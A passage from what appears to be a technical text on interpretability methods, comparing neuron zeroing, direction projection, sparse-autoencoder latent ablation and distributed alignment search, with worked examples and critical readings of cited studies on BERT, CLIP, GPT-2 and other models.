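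A hidden vector can also contain information that the network doesn't use. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested how much the information encoded in a multilingual version of BERT overlaps with the information the model uses. For grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense, they ranked the 768 dimensions of the model's word vectors in three ways, two with probes and one by comparing each dimension's average value across, for example, masculine and feminine words.

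One of the probe rankings was best at finding small sets of dimensions from which a probe could read the attribute, but the simple comparison was usually best at finding dimensions that the researchers could alter to change the attribute in the model's output. This fits the earlier result that probes and ablation pick out different units in image classifiers.

In most tests, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without raising the error rate. When the model made errors, it usually produced common words or, once 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, punctuation. It seldom produced the right word with the wrong attribute.

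Moving the values from one group's average toward another's was much more effective. To change an attribute from $z$ to $z'$, Antverg and Belinkov replaced each selected activation $h_i$ with

$$h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big),$$

where $q_i(z)$ is the dimension's average value for words with attribute $z$. Applied to 50 dimensions for Spanish gender in layer 2, this caused errors on 49% of words, and on 37% the model produced the same word with a different gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions caused errors on 1% of words and didn't change the gender of any.

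The contrast may overstate how much the model normally relies on these dimensions. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ was 8 for the top-ranked dimension, so its activation moved by eight times the average difference between the genders. The result shows that the dimensions can change a word's gender, but their ordinary values may have much less influence. Zeroing may also do more harm than the test showed, because the researchers didn't mask the words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it could already see.

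### Removing a direction

If a feature lies along a known direction $v$ with length 1, an experimenter can remove that direction instead of a coordinate:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v = (I - vv^{\top})\,h.$$

Zeroing a coordinate is the special case in which $v$ lies along one axis. In the rotated example at the start of this section, removing $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ has an effect of 4, the same as removing $(1, 0)$ before the rotation. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, the experimenter makes them the columns of a matrix $V$ and computes $(I - VV^{\top})h$.

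Projecting out a direction solves the problem of arbitrary axes but not of overlapping features. In the example with three features, removing $w_2$ completely erases feature 2, but it also lowers features 1 and 3 from 1 to 0.75 when they are active. The experimenter must also find the right direction, and a probe may find one that the network doesn't use. Like zeroing an activation, projecting out a direction removes any constant part.

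Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, removed directions from CLIP and SigLIP, models that encode images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They chose the directions along which the vectors varied least. In CLIP ViT-L/14, removing 164 of 768 directions lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 91.2% to 91.1%, while removing 164 random directions lowered it to 89.3%. In the largest SigLIP2 model they tested, removing 405 of 1,024 directions lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 88.4%, compared with 83.9% for random directions.

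The comparison with random directions isn't quite fair, because by the paper's cutoff the 164 chosen directions account for at most about 4% of the variance, while 164 random ones would account for about 21%. Removing random directions that account for the same share of the variance would better test whether the chosen ones are especially uninformative.

The directions seem to encode content that was rare in the data used to find them, so "noise" may also be the wrong word. Most of the checked images with the strongest components in these directions were placeholders for unavailable pictures. When the researchers estimated the directions from ImageNet alone, images related to Marvel movies stood out instead. A test on ordinary photographs would hardly detect such rare content.

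de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, removed directions that they expected to matter. They gave Ministral 3 (3B), a model that processes images and text, a few images from each of three classes, labeled with made-up words, and asked it to label a new image. They then learned 128 directions at one layer, out of 3,072, that brought images of the same class together. Removing some or all of these directions changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

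| Examples per class | Intact accuracy | Top 15 removed | All 128 removed | Only the other 113 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | −7.1 | −13.3 | −5.7 |
| 2 | 77.2% | −10.8 | −11.3 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 82.4% | −12.9 | −11.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 84.2% | −12.0 | −11.7 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 85.4% | −10.6 | −9.7 | +0.5 |

Removing 128 random directions never lowered the score by more than 2.5 points. The paper reports that, with two to five examples, removing the top 15 directions did more damage than removing all 128, but its table supports this only for three to five examples. This is probably because the other 113 directions slightly hinder the model, so removing them too offsets part of the damage. With three examples, the effects of removing the 15 and the 113 separately add up to −11.3 points, close to the −11.4 from removing all 128 together. Removing only the top 15 does between 0.3 and 1.5 points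 more damage than removing all 128, a difference that may be due to chance if each figure comes from about 1,000 tasks.

The larger result is more secure, since removing 15 learned directions did far more damage than removing 128 random ones. But de Senneville and colleagues overstate this result when they call these directions necessary for classifying the images. With three examples, the model still labeled about 70% of the images correctly without them, compared with 33% for guessing. Removing all 128 directions lowered scores on three other classification tests, but raised them on three of four tests of whether two images, or an image and a text, matched.

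### Removing a latent of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the hidden vectors of the first from a long list of values called latents, most of which are zero on any given input. We can write the hidden vector as

$$h = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + c + e,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $c$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Ablating latent $j$ subtracts $f_jd_j$ and leaves everything else in place, including the error $e$.

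Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the earlier example and computes its latents by the same projection and ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, latent 2 is zero, so ablating that latent changes nothing, whereas projecting out $w_2$ would reduce feature 1 to 0.75.

However, the result depends on how well the second network has identified the first network's features. If features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1, both latents are only 0.5. Ablating latent 2 then removes half of feature 2's contribution and leaves the other half in $e$. A better encoder could correct this mistake, but a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features the first network uses. An autoencoder might also split one feature among several latents, and then ablating any one of them could have little effect.

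### Searching for a causal subspace

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for directions by their effect on the output. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes it, a researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow. Gradient descent then looks for a subspace, a set of directions, that responds to interventions in the same way as one of the algorithm's variables. To test a direction $v$, the researcher copies its component from input A into a run on input B:

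$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a copy can change the output through directions the network doesn't normally use. In their smallest example, an input $x$ produces the hidden units $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit carries the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero, so the output normally depends only on the third.

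Copying the component along $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if the third unit had been copied, because the first unit's difference between the two runs has switched on the second unit. Ablating the units one at a time would have avoided this mistake, because only ablating $h_3$ changes the output.

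Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and looked for it in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes which name comes first. One search used the neurons of an MLP layer that, according to earlier research, contributed little to the task, and another used the residual stream. The table shows how far each copy reduced the logit difference and how often it changed the answer to the wrong name:

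| Part copied | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its possible directions have no effect on its output. These directions provide the disconnected part. The learned direction had a large effect only when both parts were present. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test (the remaining effect was 127.5%), so Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace searches in general.

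Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a correct direction can also have a disconnected part. When they apply the test to $h_3$ in the small example, they calculate that copying only its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject $h_3$, even though everyone agrees it is the correct direction.

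That calculation depends on leaving the connected part shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase it. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. The misleading direction has the same rescaled connected part, so it passes too. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

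Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of nearly 50% still matters, since three such components together would change the answer. The −8% for copying the whole layer is the most informative result, because it means the layer doesn't push the output toward the other name under an ordinary change of input. The effect of the learned direction therefore isn't evidence that the layer normally carries this information to the output.

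The reply also includes a good example of distributed information. Wu and colleagues learned a direction in the combined output of layer 8's attention heads, and copying it changed the answer as intended in about 48% of cases. Copying a direction learned in any single head never changed the answer as intended. This measure counts only changed answers, so individual heads may still have shifted the logits.

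### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In both GPT-2 tests, one direction had a larger effect than the whole vector containing it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In the three-unit example of Makelov and colleagues, copying from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ has an effect of 4 along $h_3$, 4 along $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and −4 along $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$. These effects sum to 4, the effect of changing the input itself.

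DAS usually trains its direction with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, so it tends to find directions of this kind. For one set of movie reviews, a direction learned in the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the output three times as much as copying the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and found that learned directions had a larger effect than copying the whole state on almost all tasks in the last state, and at most of the sites they tested in earlier layers. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

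A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a learned direction isolates a feature more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing each direction's effect with that of copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no training.
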